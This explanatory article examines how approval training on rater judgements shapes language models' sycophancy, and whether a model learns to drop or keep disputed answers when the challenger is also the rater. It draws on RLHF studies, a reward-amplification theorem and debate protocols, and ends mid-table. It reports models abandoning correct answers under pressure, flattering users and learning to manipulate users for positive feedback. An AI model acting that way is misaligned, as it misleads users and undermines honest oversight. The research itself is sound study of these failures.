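# How the identity of the challenger affects whether approval training rewards persistence or capitulation

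## What are approval training, a challenger and a rater?

Approval training uses a rater's judgement of a language model's reply, or a learned prediction of that judgement, as the reward. The rater may be a paid worker, an ordinary user or another model. Developers of chat assistants adopted the method because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers.

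Suppose someone asks a model how many days February 1900 had, and the model answers 28. The person objects that 1900 was a leap year because it is divisible by four, so the month had 29 days. The model then keeps or drops its answer in a second reply, and the same person rates that reply.

Now take the same exchange, down to the last word of the objection, and change only the ending. A judge who had no part in the dispute reads it through and rates the model's second reply. (The model was right, as it happens. Century years are leap years only if they divide by 400.)

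The claim under examination is that the first arrangement teaches a model to give way, because the person it contradicts also sets its reward, while the second teaches it to hold its ground and sound sure of itself, because an onlooker rewards whichever case looks stronger. Neither half is certain, since the person who objected might be glad to learn the rule about 400, and an onlooker might think well of a model that admits a mistake.

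### How a model learns from approval

Training begins with pre-training, in which developers adjust the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pre-trained, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

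The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts paired with good replies and train the model to produce similar ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these examples as ideal responses that humans or existing models wrote. This stage teaches the model basic question-and-answer behavior.

After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a single text, comes preference training. A rater compares replies to the same prompt, and the model learns from the comparison which kind of reply is better and which to avoid. Many developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on a piece of code. This is not approval training, because it doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Assistants are usually trained with a mix of these methods. OpenAI lists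 correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies among the things its reward signals try to capture, and says that the weighting of these signals shapes the model's behaviour.

How does a pile of comparisons turn into a reward? The classic recipe is that of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write example replies and then to rank the model's own replies, between four and nine of them for each prompt. A ranking of six replies yields fifteen pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From these pairs the team trained a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number. Training adjusts the numbers until the difference between two scores matches the odds that a rater prefers one reply to the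 other:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. A wins 50% of the time if the scores are equal, about 73% if it leads by one point, and about 88% if it leads by two. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change these percentages.

In the final step, the model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its supervised version, because a model trained too hard to raise its score starts to write replies that score well without being good. The roughly 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used in this step had no human labels. The reward model replaces the rater here, and its scores reflect whatever the raters tended to favour, including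 any preference for agreement. The raters' judgements were also fairly noisy, as the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

Some newer training methods use direct preference optimisation, which still trains on raters' choices between pairs of responses but doesn't need a separate reward model.

### Who disputes, who rates and whom the reply addresses

Three roles are easy to confuse. The challenger is whoever disputes the model's answer. This may be the user, a judge, an opposing debater, or a third party whose view the user reports, as when she writes that her accountant disagrees. The rater is whoever's judgement becomes the reward. The addressee is the person the model is replying to.

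Sometimes one person fills all three roles. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held conversations with Anthropic's models. At every turn the worker wrote a message, saw two possible replies and, in the helpfulness part of the project, chose the more helpful and honest one. A worker who disputed an answer would therefore rate the response to her own objection. This set-up, in which the person who writes the prompt also rates the replies, is called author-coupled rating. The instructions told workers that lying isn't helpful, but Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that led nowhere.

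InstructGPT mostly separated the challenger from the rater. Its prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labelers "are not the users who generated the prompts". (For the very first models, contractors did write prompts themselves.) If a customer's prompt contained an objection, the contractor who rated the replies had no pride at stake in it. But she was not entirely neutral, because her instructions asked her to work out what the customer wanted and, during training, to put helpfulness to that customer first. A rater from outside the conversation can therefore still rate on the user's behalf, which a simple distinction between user and third-party ratings hides.

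Users also rate replies directly. In April 2025 OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward for a GPT‑4o update, which it began to withdraw three days after the rollout because the model had become too eager to please. The rater can also be a model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a judging model scored each reply from 0 to 9, and that score was the reward across about 117,000 user instructions.

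From here on, a judge is a rater who decides between answers or advocates and did not write the original question. Two protocols from safety research include a formal role for the judge.

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train models on questions too hard for a human to judge unaided. In their proposal, the models take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. More recent work, such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), also considers using a weaker model as the judge.

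In consultancy, a single advocate argues for one answer to a judge, who may question the advocate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned the advocate the wrong answer half the time. They meant the set-up as a worst-case version of ordinary training on human feedback, in which one possibly dishonest expert talks to one person who can't check the expert's claims.

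| Arrangement | Who can dispute the answer | Who rates | Whom the reply addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers chatting with a model | the crowdworker | the same crowdworker | the same crowdworker |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in ChatGPT | the user | the same user | the same user |
| InstructGPT, on customers' prompts | the customer | a contractor | the customer |
| Scores from a judging model | the user | the judging model | the user |
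| Consultancy | the judge | the judge | the judge |
| Debate | the opposing debater, sometimes the judge too | the judge | the judge |

Consultancy is hard to place in this table. A judge who questions the advocate is both challenger and rater, like the crowdworker, but she usually starts with no answer of her own to defend. We can't infer from her holding both roles that she rewards concession the way an annoyed user might.

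### Persistence, concession and capitulation

Persistence means keeping the disputed answer after a challenge, and concession means dropping or changing it. Either can be right or wrong. The model that sticks to 28 days for February 1900 persists correctly. If it had first answered 29 and the user had then cited the rule about 400, sticking to 29 would also be persistence, but it would be a mistake. Likewise, changing 28 to 29 and changing 29 to 28 are both concessions.

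Capitulation is a concession that the challenger's evidence or argument does not warrant. The new answer may still be correct. Suppose the correct answer is 28, the model says 29, the user replies only "no, wrong", and the model switches to 28. The user gave it almost no reason to change its answer, though even a bare "no" is a little evidence, because people presumably object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. How much that evidence ought to count is hard to settle, and much of the disagreement about whether yielding is a fault is about this question.

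Sycophancy is siding with the user's apparent view beyond what the evidence supports. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it similarly, as affirming a user's stance even against factual accuracy or sound judgement. Others also use the word for flattery, emotional validation or a softened tone. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours. Individual researchers differed a lot over where the boundary lies, but on average they gave the highest sycophancy rating to changing from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back.

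Sycophancy and capitulation overlap, but each can occur without the other. A model that praises a bad poem is sycophantic even if nobody has challenged it, and a model can capitulate when there is no user to flatter, as when it gives in to an opposing debater's weak argument. The distinction matters for the claim about raters because most of the measurements concern users. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 deal with models that openly side with a user's factual error.

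### Counting changed answers

Researchers usually measure yielding by challenging a model's answers and counting the changes. A change from right to wrong is called regressive, and one from wrong to right is called progressive. The terms come from *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which tested ChatGPT‑4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, on 500 algebra questions and 500 medical questions.

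A grading model first marked each answer against a reference. Each rebuttal then argued against the model's first answer, supporting a wrong answer if the model had been right and the right answer if it had been wrong. The rebuttals came in four strengths, each adding to the last: a plain statement that the answer was incorrect, an appeal to the speaker's authority, a justification, and a citation with an abstract. Half continued the same conversation, and the other half were "preemptive", arguing in a fresh conversation against an answer the model had not yet given there. Fanous and colleagues sent eight rebuttals for each of 3,000 first answers, or 24,000 queries, and analysed the 15,345 replies that remained after they discarded refusals and irrelevant ones.

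The models changed their answers in 58.19% of these cases, with 43.52% progressive and 14.66% regressive. SycEval calls both kinds sycophancy, but that label is hard to defend for progressive changes, since a model should drop a wrong answer when someone gives it the right one with reasons. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reuses the test, calls progressive change "not clearly an error" and concentrates on the regressive rate.

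The 14.66% understates how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, because both percentages are out of all 15,345 replies, including those where the model had started out wrong and no regressive change was possible. Yang and colleagues count changes from initially correct answers, so their rates can't be compared with SycEval's. SycEval's rates also depend on its mix of subjects. In algebra Fanous and colleagues counted 4,853 progressive changes and 531 regressive ones, about nine to one, while in medicine they counted 1,826 and 1,719. Some of that gap may only reflect how often the models got each subject wrong to begin with. To check the grading, one mathematics undergraduate and one doctor marked only 20 answers each.

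Still, the two measures are more useful together than either is alone, provided each is calculated over the proper base. A model that gives in to every objection would score 100% on both. One that never changes its answer would score zero on both, though its regressive rate alone would make it look good. A model with good judgement would have a high progressive rate and a low regressive one.

SycEval has a challenger, which always writes as the user, but no rater. The ratings that shaped the model were collected before the test, and the score alone isn't enough to tell whether they came from people rating replies to their own objections or from third parties reading the conversation. Linking the behaviour to the rater requires evidence from the training itself, or a comparison between models that learned from different raters.

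## Why would it matter whether the challenger is also the rater?

A rater affects a language model only through the reward. Who does the rating therefore matters if the user who disputed an answer and a judge who only read the exchange favour different replies, and if the resulting differences in reward change the model's behaviour. Shapira and colleagues worked out how reward changes behaviour in an idealised form of approval training. Whether the two raters favour different replies is an empirical question about people and judging models.

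### How reward changes behaviour

Shapira and colleagues combine the reward with the penalty for moving away from the supervised version, which they call the base policy, into one quantity to maximise:

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the base model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. β (beta) sets the weight of reward relative to this distance. The model hardly changes when β is close to zero, and moves far toward whatever scores best when β is large.

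This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the trained model's probability of giving a particular reply is

trained probability = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. (It equals the average of e^(β × reward) over the base model's replies.) Suppose the base model gives two replies equally often and one of them earns a point more. At β = 1, the trained model gives the better-paid reply about 2.7 times as often as the other.

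To follow a kind of behaviour instead of a single reply, let g be a number that measures the behaviour, for example 1 if the reply concedes and 0 if it persists. The trained model's average g is the base model's average of g × e^(β × reward), divided by Z. Subtracting the base model's average g leaves

change in average g = Cov(g, e^(β × reward)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, taken here over the base model's own replies to the prompt. It is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. So training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the replies that show it tend to have larger weights e^(β × reward).

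The theorem holds for any bounded measure g, meaning one with upper and lower limits. Shapira and colleagues apply it to agreement with a user's false belief. Concession is broader because it includes giving way to correct objections and to challengers other than the user. The theorem covers concession too, but applying it this way, as the next example does, goes beyond their paper.

### A model that concedes 40% of the time

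If every reply either concedes or persists, the theorem takes a simpler form:

change in the share of concessions = p × (1 − p) × (C − K) / Z

Here p is the share of the base model's replies that concede, C is the average of e^(β × reward) among those replies, and K is the same average among the replies that keep the disputed answer.

In the dispute over February 1900, the base model might concede 40% of the time when a user raises that objection. If the user rates the replies herself and prefers the conceding one in 73% of comparisons, the reward gap is about one point, so persisting replies can score 0 and conceding replies 1. At β = 1, K is 1, C is 2.72 and Z is 0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 1, or 1.69. The probability of conceding rises by 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.72 / 1.69, or about 0.24, so the trained model concedes about 64% of the time.

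If a judge does the rating instead and prefers the persisting reply in 73% of comparisons, the gap becomes −1, C falls to 0.37, Z falls to 0.75, and concessions drop to about 20%. The prompt, the base model and the strength of training are the same in both cases, but the model trained on the challenger's ratings concedes roughly three times as often.

A quicker calculation gives the same figures. When all conceding replies earn one score and all persisting replies earn another, training multiplies the odds of conceding by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the conceding score minus the persisting score. The odds start at 2 to 3, so at β = 2 the probability of conceding becomes 83% with the user's ratings and 8% with the judge's.

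Because of the factor p × (1 − p), training wouldn't move some models at all. If the base model always persists, p is zero and there are no conceding replies for training to make more common, and if it always concedes, there are no persisting ones. Shapira and colleagues point out that the product is close to zero for a base model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, which "effectively eliminates" the amplification.

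That is true at moderate β, but a rare habit can become common when β is large. A base model that concedes 1% of the time rises only to 2.7% at β = 1 with a reward gap of 1, but reaches 60% at β = 5. Real models give almost no reply a probability of exactly zero, so hard training on a steady reward gap can have this effect. In this idealised picture, it can't start a habit from nothing. The rival explanation that yielding begins before approval training therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, because p is set before that training starts.

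The formula is idealised because it lets the trained model set the probability of every reply to every prompt separately. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training has limited data, model capacity and computing power. Real training also adjusts parameters that all prompts share, so a habit rewarded in one setting can appear in others. A model could learn to yield in rated chats and then yield in a debate, where yielding loses. The formula can't predict this because it treats each prompt separately.

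### From a rater's choices to a reward gap

The example assumed that a 73% preference produces a score gap of 1. This comes from inverting the formula that reward models use to predict choices between replies. If a rater prefers one reply to another with probability P, the difference between the replies' scores should be the log-odds of that preference, ln(P / (1 − P)), which is 0.99 for P = 0.73.

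Only comparisons between a conceding reply and a persisting one can show which kind the rater favours. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that the rater prefers the conceding reply, then average them over the replies the base model would give. When the scoring formula can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the average reward for conceding minus the average reward for persisting.

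A rater can prefer concession in most pairs and still produce a gap in the other direction, because the average is over log-odds. Suppose 90% of conceding replies beat a persisting reply with probability 0.6, while the other 10% grovel so badly that they win only 2% of the time. Concession then wins about 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the ordinary replies and −3.89 for the grovelling ones, and their weighted average is slightly below zero. So winning 73% of pairs gives a gap of 1 only if the preference is about that strong in every pair. How often raters side with the user isn't enough to predict what training will do.

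Raters can also be inconsistent in ways that no set of scores could match, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four replies in which the average log-odds favour agreement (+0.32) but the best-fitting reward model slightly disfavours it (−0.07). They also prove that the gap can fall short of the average log-odds by at most ε / (δ × (1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs and all preferences, true and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the errors average 5 percentage points and no preference is more lopsided than 90 to 10, the shortfall is at most 0.56. The gap would then still be positive if the average log-odds were 1, but might not be if they were 0.3.

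The average gap determines the direction of change only when β is small. As β grows, a few replies with very high scores count for more. For example, the user in the leap-year dispute might dislike most contradictions but love a good explanation. Suppose conceding replies all score 1, while persisting replies mostly score 0, but one in ten explains the 400-year rule so clearly that it scores 3. The average gap still favours conceding, by 0.7. At β = 0.5, concessions rise from 40% to 45%, but at β = 2 they fall to 11%, because a score of 3 now carries a weight of about 400. Shapira and colleagues use a similar example to prove that stronger training can reverse the direction. A user who dislikes being contradicted might therefore still teach a model to persist, if she likes some of its persisting replies enough.

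Developers can also use a reward model after training. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N replies and the system returns the one with the highest score, so only the ranking of the scores affects which reply is returned. Suppose the language model concedes in 40% of its replies and N is four. If every conceding reply outscores every persisting one, the system will return a concession 87% of the time. If the ranking is reversed, it will return a concession about 3% of the time.

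### What the theorem leaves open

None of these formulas contains a term for who the rater is. The rater's identity can affect the result only by changing the sign or size of the gap. Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on public reward models and found that both its sign and size varied from prompt to prompt.

A user who challenges the model and then rates its reply may reward concession, because she has just committed herself to a view and rates within seconds, before she could find out that she was wrong. These reasons matter less if she mainly wants the right answer. A separate judge has no position of his own to protect, so he may reward whichever reply makes the better case. But a judge who shares the user's false belief will think the model is right to give in.

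Another part of the claim is that judges teach models to sound sure of themselves. The theorem would apply unchanged if g measured confidence, say from 0 for heavy hedging to 1 for flat assertion. Confidence would rise if confident replies earned more reward, which seems most likely when the judge can't check the facts and has little besides tone to go on.

A model can learn to concede to users and persist before judges only if something in the prompt differs between the two cases, such as instructions that describe a debate or a transcript that contains an opponent's speeches. The exchange about February 1900 reads the same whoever rates the last reply, so the model has no information about which kind of rater it will get. Suppose half of the ratings on such exchanges come from users who prefer concession 73% of the time, and half from judges who prefer persistence 73% of the time. The pooled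 preference is 50%, the gap is zero, and the model goes on conceding 40% of the time. Without a difference in the prompt, training teaches the model a single compromise, which depends on how much each kind of rater contributes.

### Four arrangements

Who rates is only part of the story, since the thing that earns the reward differs too.

| Arrangement | Who disputes the answer | Who rates | What earns the reward | Likely direction |
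|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat rated by its user | the user | the same user | a reply that she prefers | concession, if she dislikes being contradicted |
| Chat rated by an outsider | the user | a contractor or judging model | a reply that the outsider prefers | depends on the outsider's knowledge and instructions |
| Debate | the opposing debater | the judge | the judge's verdict for the debater's answer | persistence |
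| Consultancy, with the consultant paid for persuading | the judge, through questions | the same judge | the judge's acceptance of the consultant's answer | persistence |

Consultancy complicates the simple claim that training rewards capitulation when the challenger is also the rater. The judge fills both roles, yet training is likely to reward persistence. If the consultant is rewarded only when the judge accepts its assigned answer, it loses the reward by dropping that answer, even if the judge appreciates the concession. The judge's irritation with a stubborn consultant matters only if it changes the verdict on the answer. A chat user, by contrast, can reward the model for abandoning its answer, because the reward isn't tied to the model's initial position.

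Comparisons between ordinary chat and debate are hard to interpret because the two differ in both who rates and what they judge. In chat, the person disputing the answer chooses between replies, while in debate an onlooker gives a verdict on an answer. If debaters turned out to be more stubborn than chat assistants, either difference could be the cause. To isolate the effect of the rater's identity, one would have to compare users who rate replies to their own objections with outsiders who rate the same replies.

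The outsider's instructions matter as well. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this with a judging model as the outsider. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, they had a language model write one scoring guide that favoured the value and one that favoured its opposite. The guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each guide and tested it on messages in which users made doubtful claims.

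After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on guides that favoured the values wrongly went along with the user 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for the models trained on the opposite guides. The difference is small, but it went the same way for all 20 values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose those values because they seemed likely to favour agreement. With 20 random values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore can't show how often real scoring guides have this flaw, but it does show that a judge with no stake in the conversation can teach a model to go along with the user if the guide equates kindness with agreement.

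### What a debater gains by conceding

Suppose a debater gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let w be its chance of winning if it keeps defending its answer. Conceding the whole question guarantees a reward of 0, while persisting gives w on average. Conceding therefore changes the expected reward by −w, so persisting is better rewarded whenever there is any chance of winning, whether the answer is right or wrong.

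How strongly training rewards persistence depends on w. With average payoffs as the reward and a model that again starts out conceding 40% of the time, training at β = 1 lowers the concession rate to about 29% if w is 0.5, but only to about 38% if w is 0.1. Even a debater with a hopeless case has a small incentive to persist and none to concede.

That changes only if the rules give a credit for conceding that is larger than w. With a credit of 0.3, a debater with a 50% chance of winning should keep arguing and one with a 10% chance should concede. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, an assumption behind the case for debate, such a credit would mostly lead debaters who are wrong to concede. Without a credit, the judge has to tell which stubborn debaters are right.

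Training could still reward smaller concessions, such as admitting an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the answer. If the opponent catches the slip, denying it could make the judge trust the debater less, while admitting it might raise the debater's chance of winning from, say, 0.5 to 0.6. Anyone who counts concessions in debates therefore has to separate side points from the main answer, because training could make debaters admit more slips and still abandon fewer answers.

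Shapira and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the reward for a given reply stays the same throughout training. In a debate it usually doesn't, since the opponent is often learning too. An opponent that gets better at exposing false denials makes denial less profitable, and one that learns to bluff may win concessions it doesn't deserve, so the value of w shifts during training. The theorem can describe which way training pushes a debater against a fixed opponent, but it can't predict where two debaters that are both learning will end up. The comparison over the whole question is more reliable, because whatever the opponent learns, a debater that gives up has lost, and one that keeps arguing can do no worse than lose. Debate experiments can test whether trained models behave this way.

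### The author-coupling conjecture

The closest thing to a formal statement of the claim is a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues about why raters would favour replies that agree with a user's false belief. Raters may like replies that are supportive or save the user's face, even if they don't share the belief. Or they may favour replies that match their own beliefs, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement.

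In author-coupled rating, the rater is the user and so holds the user's beliefs, while an outside rater may not. If self-agreement is an important cause of the preference for agreement, using an outside rater should weaken that preference. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that "author-coupled RLHF yields more sycophantic rewards and policies than independent-labeler RLHF". RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is approval training in which people do the rating.

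The effect of using the challenger as the rater depends on how common the mistake is. Suppose raters who believe the leap-year myth prefer the conceding reply 73% of the time, and raters who know better prefer the persisting reply 73% of the time. The user believes the myth, so training on her ratings raises concessions from 40% to 64%, as before. If one in five outside raters believes it, their pooled ratings favour concession only 36% of the time, and training on them lowers concessions to about 27%. If four in five believe it, training on their ratings raises concessions to 54%. For a widespread misconception, training on independent ratings would have nearly the same effect as training on the user's.

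The conjecture is also narrower than the claim about challengers. It compares degrees of sycophancy, so it could be true even if outside raters also rewarded agreement, just less. It does not imply that outsiders will reward persistence or a confident tone. It does, however, cover any belief the user reveals, including in a first question, and not only objections to an answer. If the main cause of sycophancy is that raters like supportive replies, changing the rater might not help much, because an outsider can like those replies too.

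Researchers could test this conjecture directly by collecting ratings of the same replies from the prompt writers and from separate raters, training a model on each set of ratings, and comparing how often the two models concede. No one seems to have published such a test as of October 2026, but several studies provide indirect evidence.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked crowdworkers to choose between replies to users who held misconceptions. Although these raters were independent of the users, they sometimes preferred the sycophantic reply. They may have shared the user's mistake or been convinced by a well-written false reply. The study had no matching group of raters who had written the messages themselves, so it can't show whether separating the roles reduced this preference.

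*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found in simulated experiments that models trained on users' own ratings could learn to manipulate particular users to get positive feedback. The experiments weren't about disputed answers, and the paper adds that any form of feedback is at least somewhat open to gaming.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closest to comparing the two kinds of rating in real data. They had a language model grade the replies in three public collections of human comparisons by how far each agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the crowdworker conversations that Bai and colleagues collected, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a site where ordinary users vote between two models' replies,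 and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection built to record people's differing values.

These results seem to offer some support, because the raters who acted as users favoured agreement most. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think some of the contrast comes from the rating procedures, which may put raters in different roles. But much of the agreement was deserved, and the differences shrank to 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points when the analysis included only replies that wrongly went along with the user. The ordering also isn't stable. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the preference for agreeable replies was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but only 3.4 points among the crowdworkers and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. If rating one's own conversation were the main cause, the crowdworkers should look more like the Arena's voters.

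The collections also differ in what people discussed and how the replies were generated. Factual claims appear in 91.7% of the crowdworker conversations that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded and in 59.4% of those from Community Alignment. For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) had the model generate its candidate replies together so that they would express different values. Their raters may have been choosing between values more often than between agreement and correction, and the two replies were equally agreeable in almost 70% of the pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any model on these ratings, so their figures bear only on the conjecture's claim about rewards, not its claim about trained models.

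## Do raters who dispute an answer reward the model for giving way?

The most direct evidence would come from people who object to a model's answer and then choose between a reply that concedes and one that persists. No published analysis seems to isolate those choices. Researchers have measured how raters treat agreement in general, used reward models to score replies to "Are you sure?", and trained models on the approval of simulated users. OpenAI also came close to an accidental experiment when it changed how ChatGPT learned from its users.

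### Raters who wrote the prompt

Anthropic's crowdworkers rated replies to their own messages, but they chatted for pay, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe them as being in a "simulated user role". A worker who typed a doubtful claim to keep a conversation going had less reason to defend it than someone who believed it.

Chatbot Arena voters and ChatGPT users who click the thumbs also rate replies to their own messages. An Arena voter compares two replies, usually from different models, so some of her apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for the better model. A ChatGPT user usually sees only one reply, so if it endorses her mistake, she sees no correction that might make her reconsider.

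The main alternative is a rater who judges replies to strangers' prompts, like most of InstructGPT's contractors. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments that allow a rough comparison between people with and without a personal stake. In one, 804 participants read about a hypothetical quarrel, modelled on Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the poster, and saw a reply that either endorsed the poster's conduct or didn't. In the other, 800 participants discussed a past conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a model that the team had modified to be sycophantic or not.

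On a seven-point scale, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies an estimated 0.64 points higher for the hypothetical quarrels and 0.46 points higher for the real ones, with overlapping margins of error. People may therefore reward affirmation even when they only imagine being in a quarrel. The experiments differed in length and format, however, so the similar figures are not conclusive. Endorsing someone's conduct is also different from dropping an answer they have disputed.

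### What the crowdworkers' choices favoured

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* also uses Anthropic's crowdworker ratings, to study why assistants agree with people. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the beliefs the user had stated or implied. They then fitted a regression that used these comparisons to predict which reply the worker chose. It correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

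Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply raters chose, although an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen. All the effects were small, with no single feature changing a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points when the others stayed equal.

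If agreement had the full six-point effect, raters would choose the agreeing reply 56% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24. With that gap, a model that starts out conceding 40% of the time would concede 46% of the time at β = 1 and 69% at β = 5. A preference this weak therefore matters mostly when developers optimize strongly for it. The regression also includes agreement with true beliefs, and it controls for truthfulness only as far as GPT-4 could judge it.

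In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues prepared three replies to each of 266 misconceptions. One agreed persuasively, one only corrected the user, and one also explained why the user was wrong. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time. Explained corrections usually scored higher than agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions agreement scored higher 45% of the time.

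This comparison put the bare corrections at a disadvantage, because the team used another of Anthropic's reward models to select each agreeing reply from 4,096 candidates, while people wrote the corrections without any such selection. Still, it suggests that how a model disagrees matters a good deal, and that a contradiction without reasons is especially likely to lose to an agreeing reply.

Independent human raters without internet access also compared the agreeing replies with the explained corrections, with five raters judging each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

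Sharma and colleagues also found mixed results when a model optimises for such scores. When they used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies were less likely than unselected ones to repeat users' mistakes or adopt their suggested answers. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and slanted its feedback further toward what users said they liked. Some of this behaviour was present before that stage began. Neither experiment measured how often the model backed down after "Are you sure?", so the results are evidence about agreement but not direct evidence about concession.

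The reward model's scores also depended on what the user asked for. When the team began the conversation with a request for truthful answers, selecting replies by those scores consistently produced less sycophancy. So even a reward model trained partly on author-coupled ratings doesn't favor agreement with every user.

### Reward gaps after "Are you sure?"

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap itself, using prompts from factual question sets. In some prompts the user offers a guess, for example that muscle turns into fat if you stop exercising. In others the model has already answered, and the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

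For each prompt they generated 128 replies, instructing the model to support the user's position in 64 of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. When the user had challenged an earlier answer, the first instruction told the model to change that answer and justify the change. The gap between the two sets is therefore close to a direct measure of the reward for conceding.

Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, scored the replies. They rewarded giving way on roughly 30–40% of prompts, where the agreeing replies had a higher average score than the correcting ones. This happened slightly more often after "Are you sure?" than after a volunteered guess.

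There are several reasons not to lean too hard on the exact figure:

- The two instructions changed the style of the replies as well as their content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone, and they did not control for length or sentiment.
- Not every prompt contains a misconception. One of the listed variants has the user suggest the correct answer, and one of the example prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.
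- Companies often use much larger, private reward models, which may behave differently.

The measurement shows what the reward models learned from their data, but not whether ratings by the people who wrote the prompts would have produced a larger gap than ratings by outsiders.

Shapira and colleagues then checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to a different model's replies. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had scored higher. They used the same reward model to divide the prompts and select the replies, so some match was likely, but the gap still predicted the direction of change for replies that a different model had written without instructions to agree or correct.

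After reinforcement learning, a public model was more sycophantic across all prompts than its supervised starting point, even though correction scored higher on most of them. A few prompts with large gaps could account for this, or a habit of agreeing could have spread from prompts where it scored higher to prompts where it didn't. The training run may also have used a different reward from the one behind these scores, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

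### Defensive users and open ones

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis of human preference data helps with a different question, whether raters favour agreement more when the user doesn't want to hear disagreement. They graded 41,783 examples in which the user made at least one claim, and they labelled how open each user was to disagreement. A user with low openness sounds defensive or upset, looks for validation, or treats the matter as settled. That isn't the same as disputing an answer, but it is the closest thing in these data.

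The table breaks down the preference for agreeable replies, in percentage points, by the user's claim and openness.

| User's claim | User's openness | Crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | low | +19.3 | +21.8 | +8.6 |
| Valid | high | +13.9 | +13.4 | +3.2 |
| Contested | low | +19.5 | +18.8 | +6.2 |
| Contested | medium | +11.7 | +6.0 | +11.6 |
| Invalid | high | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |

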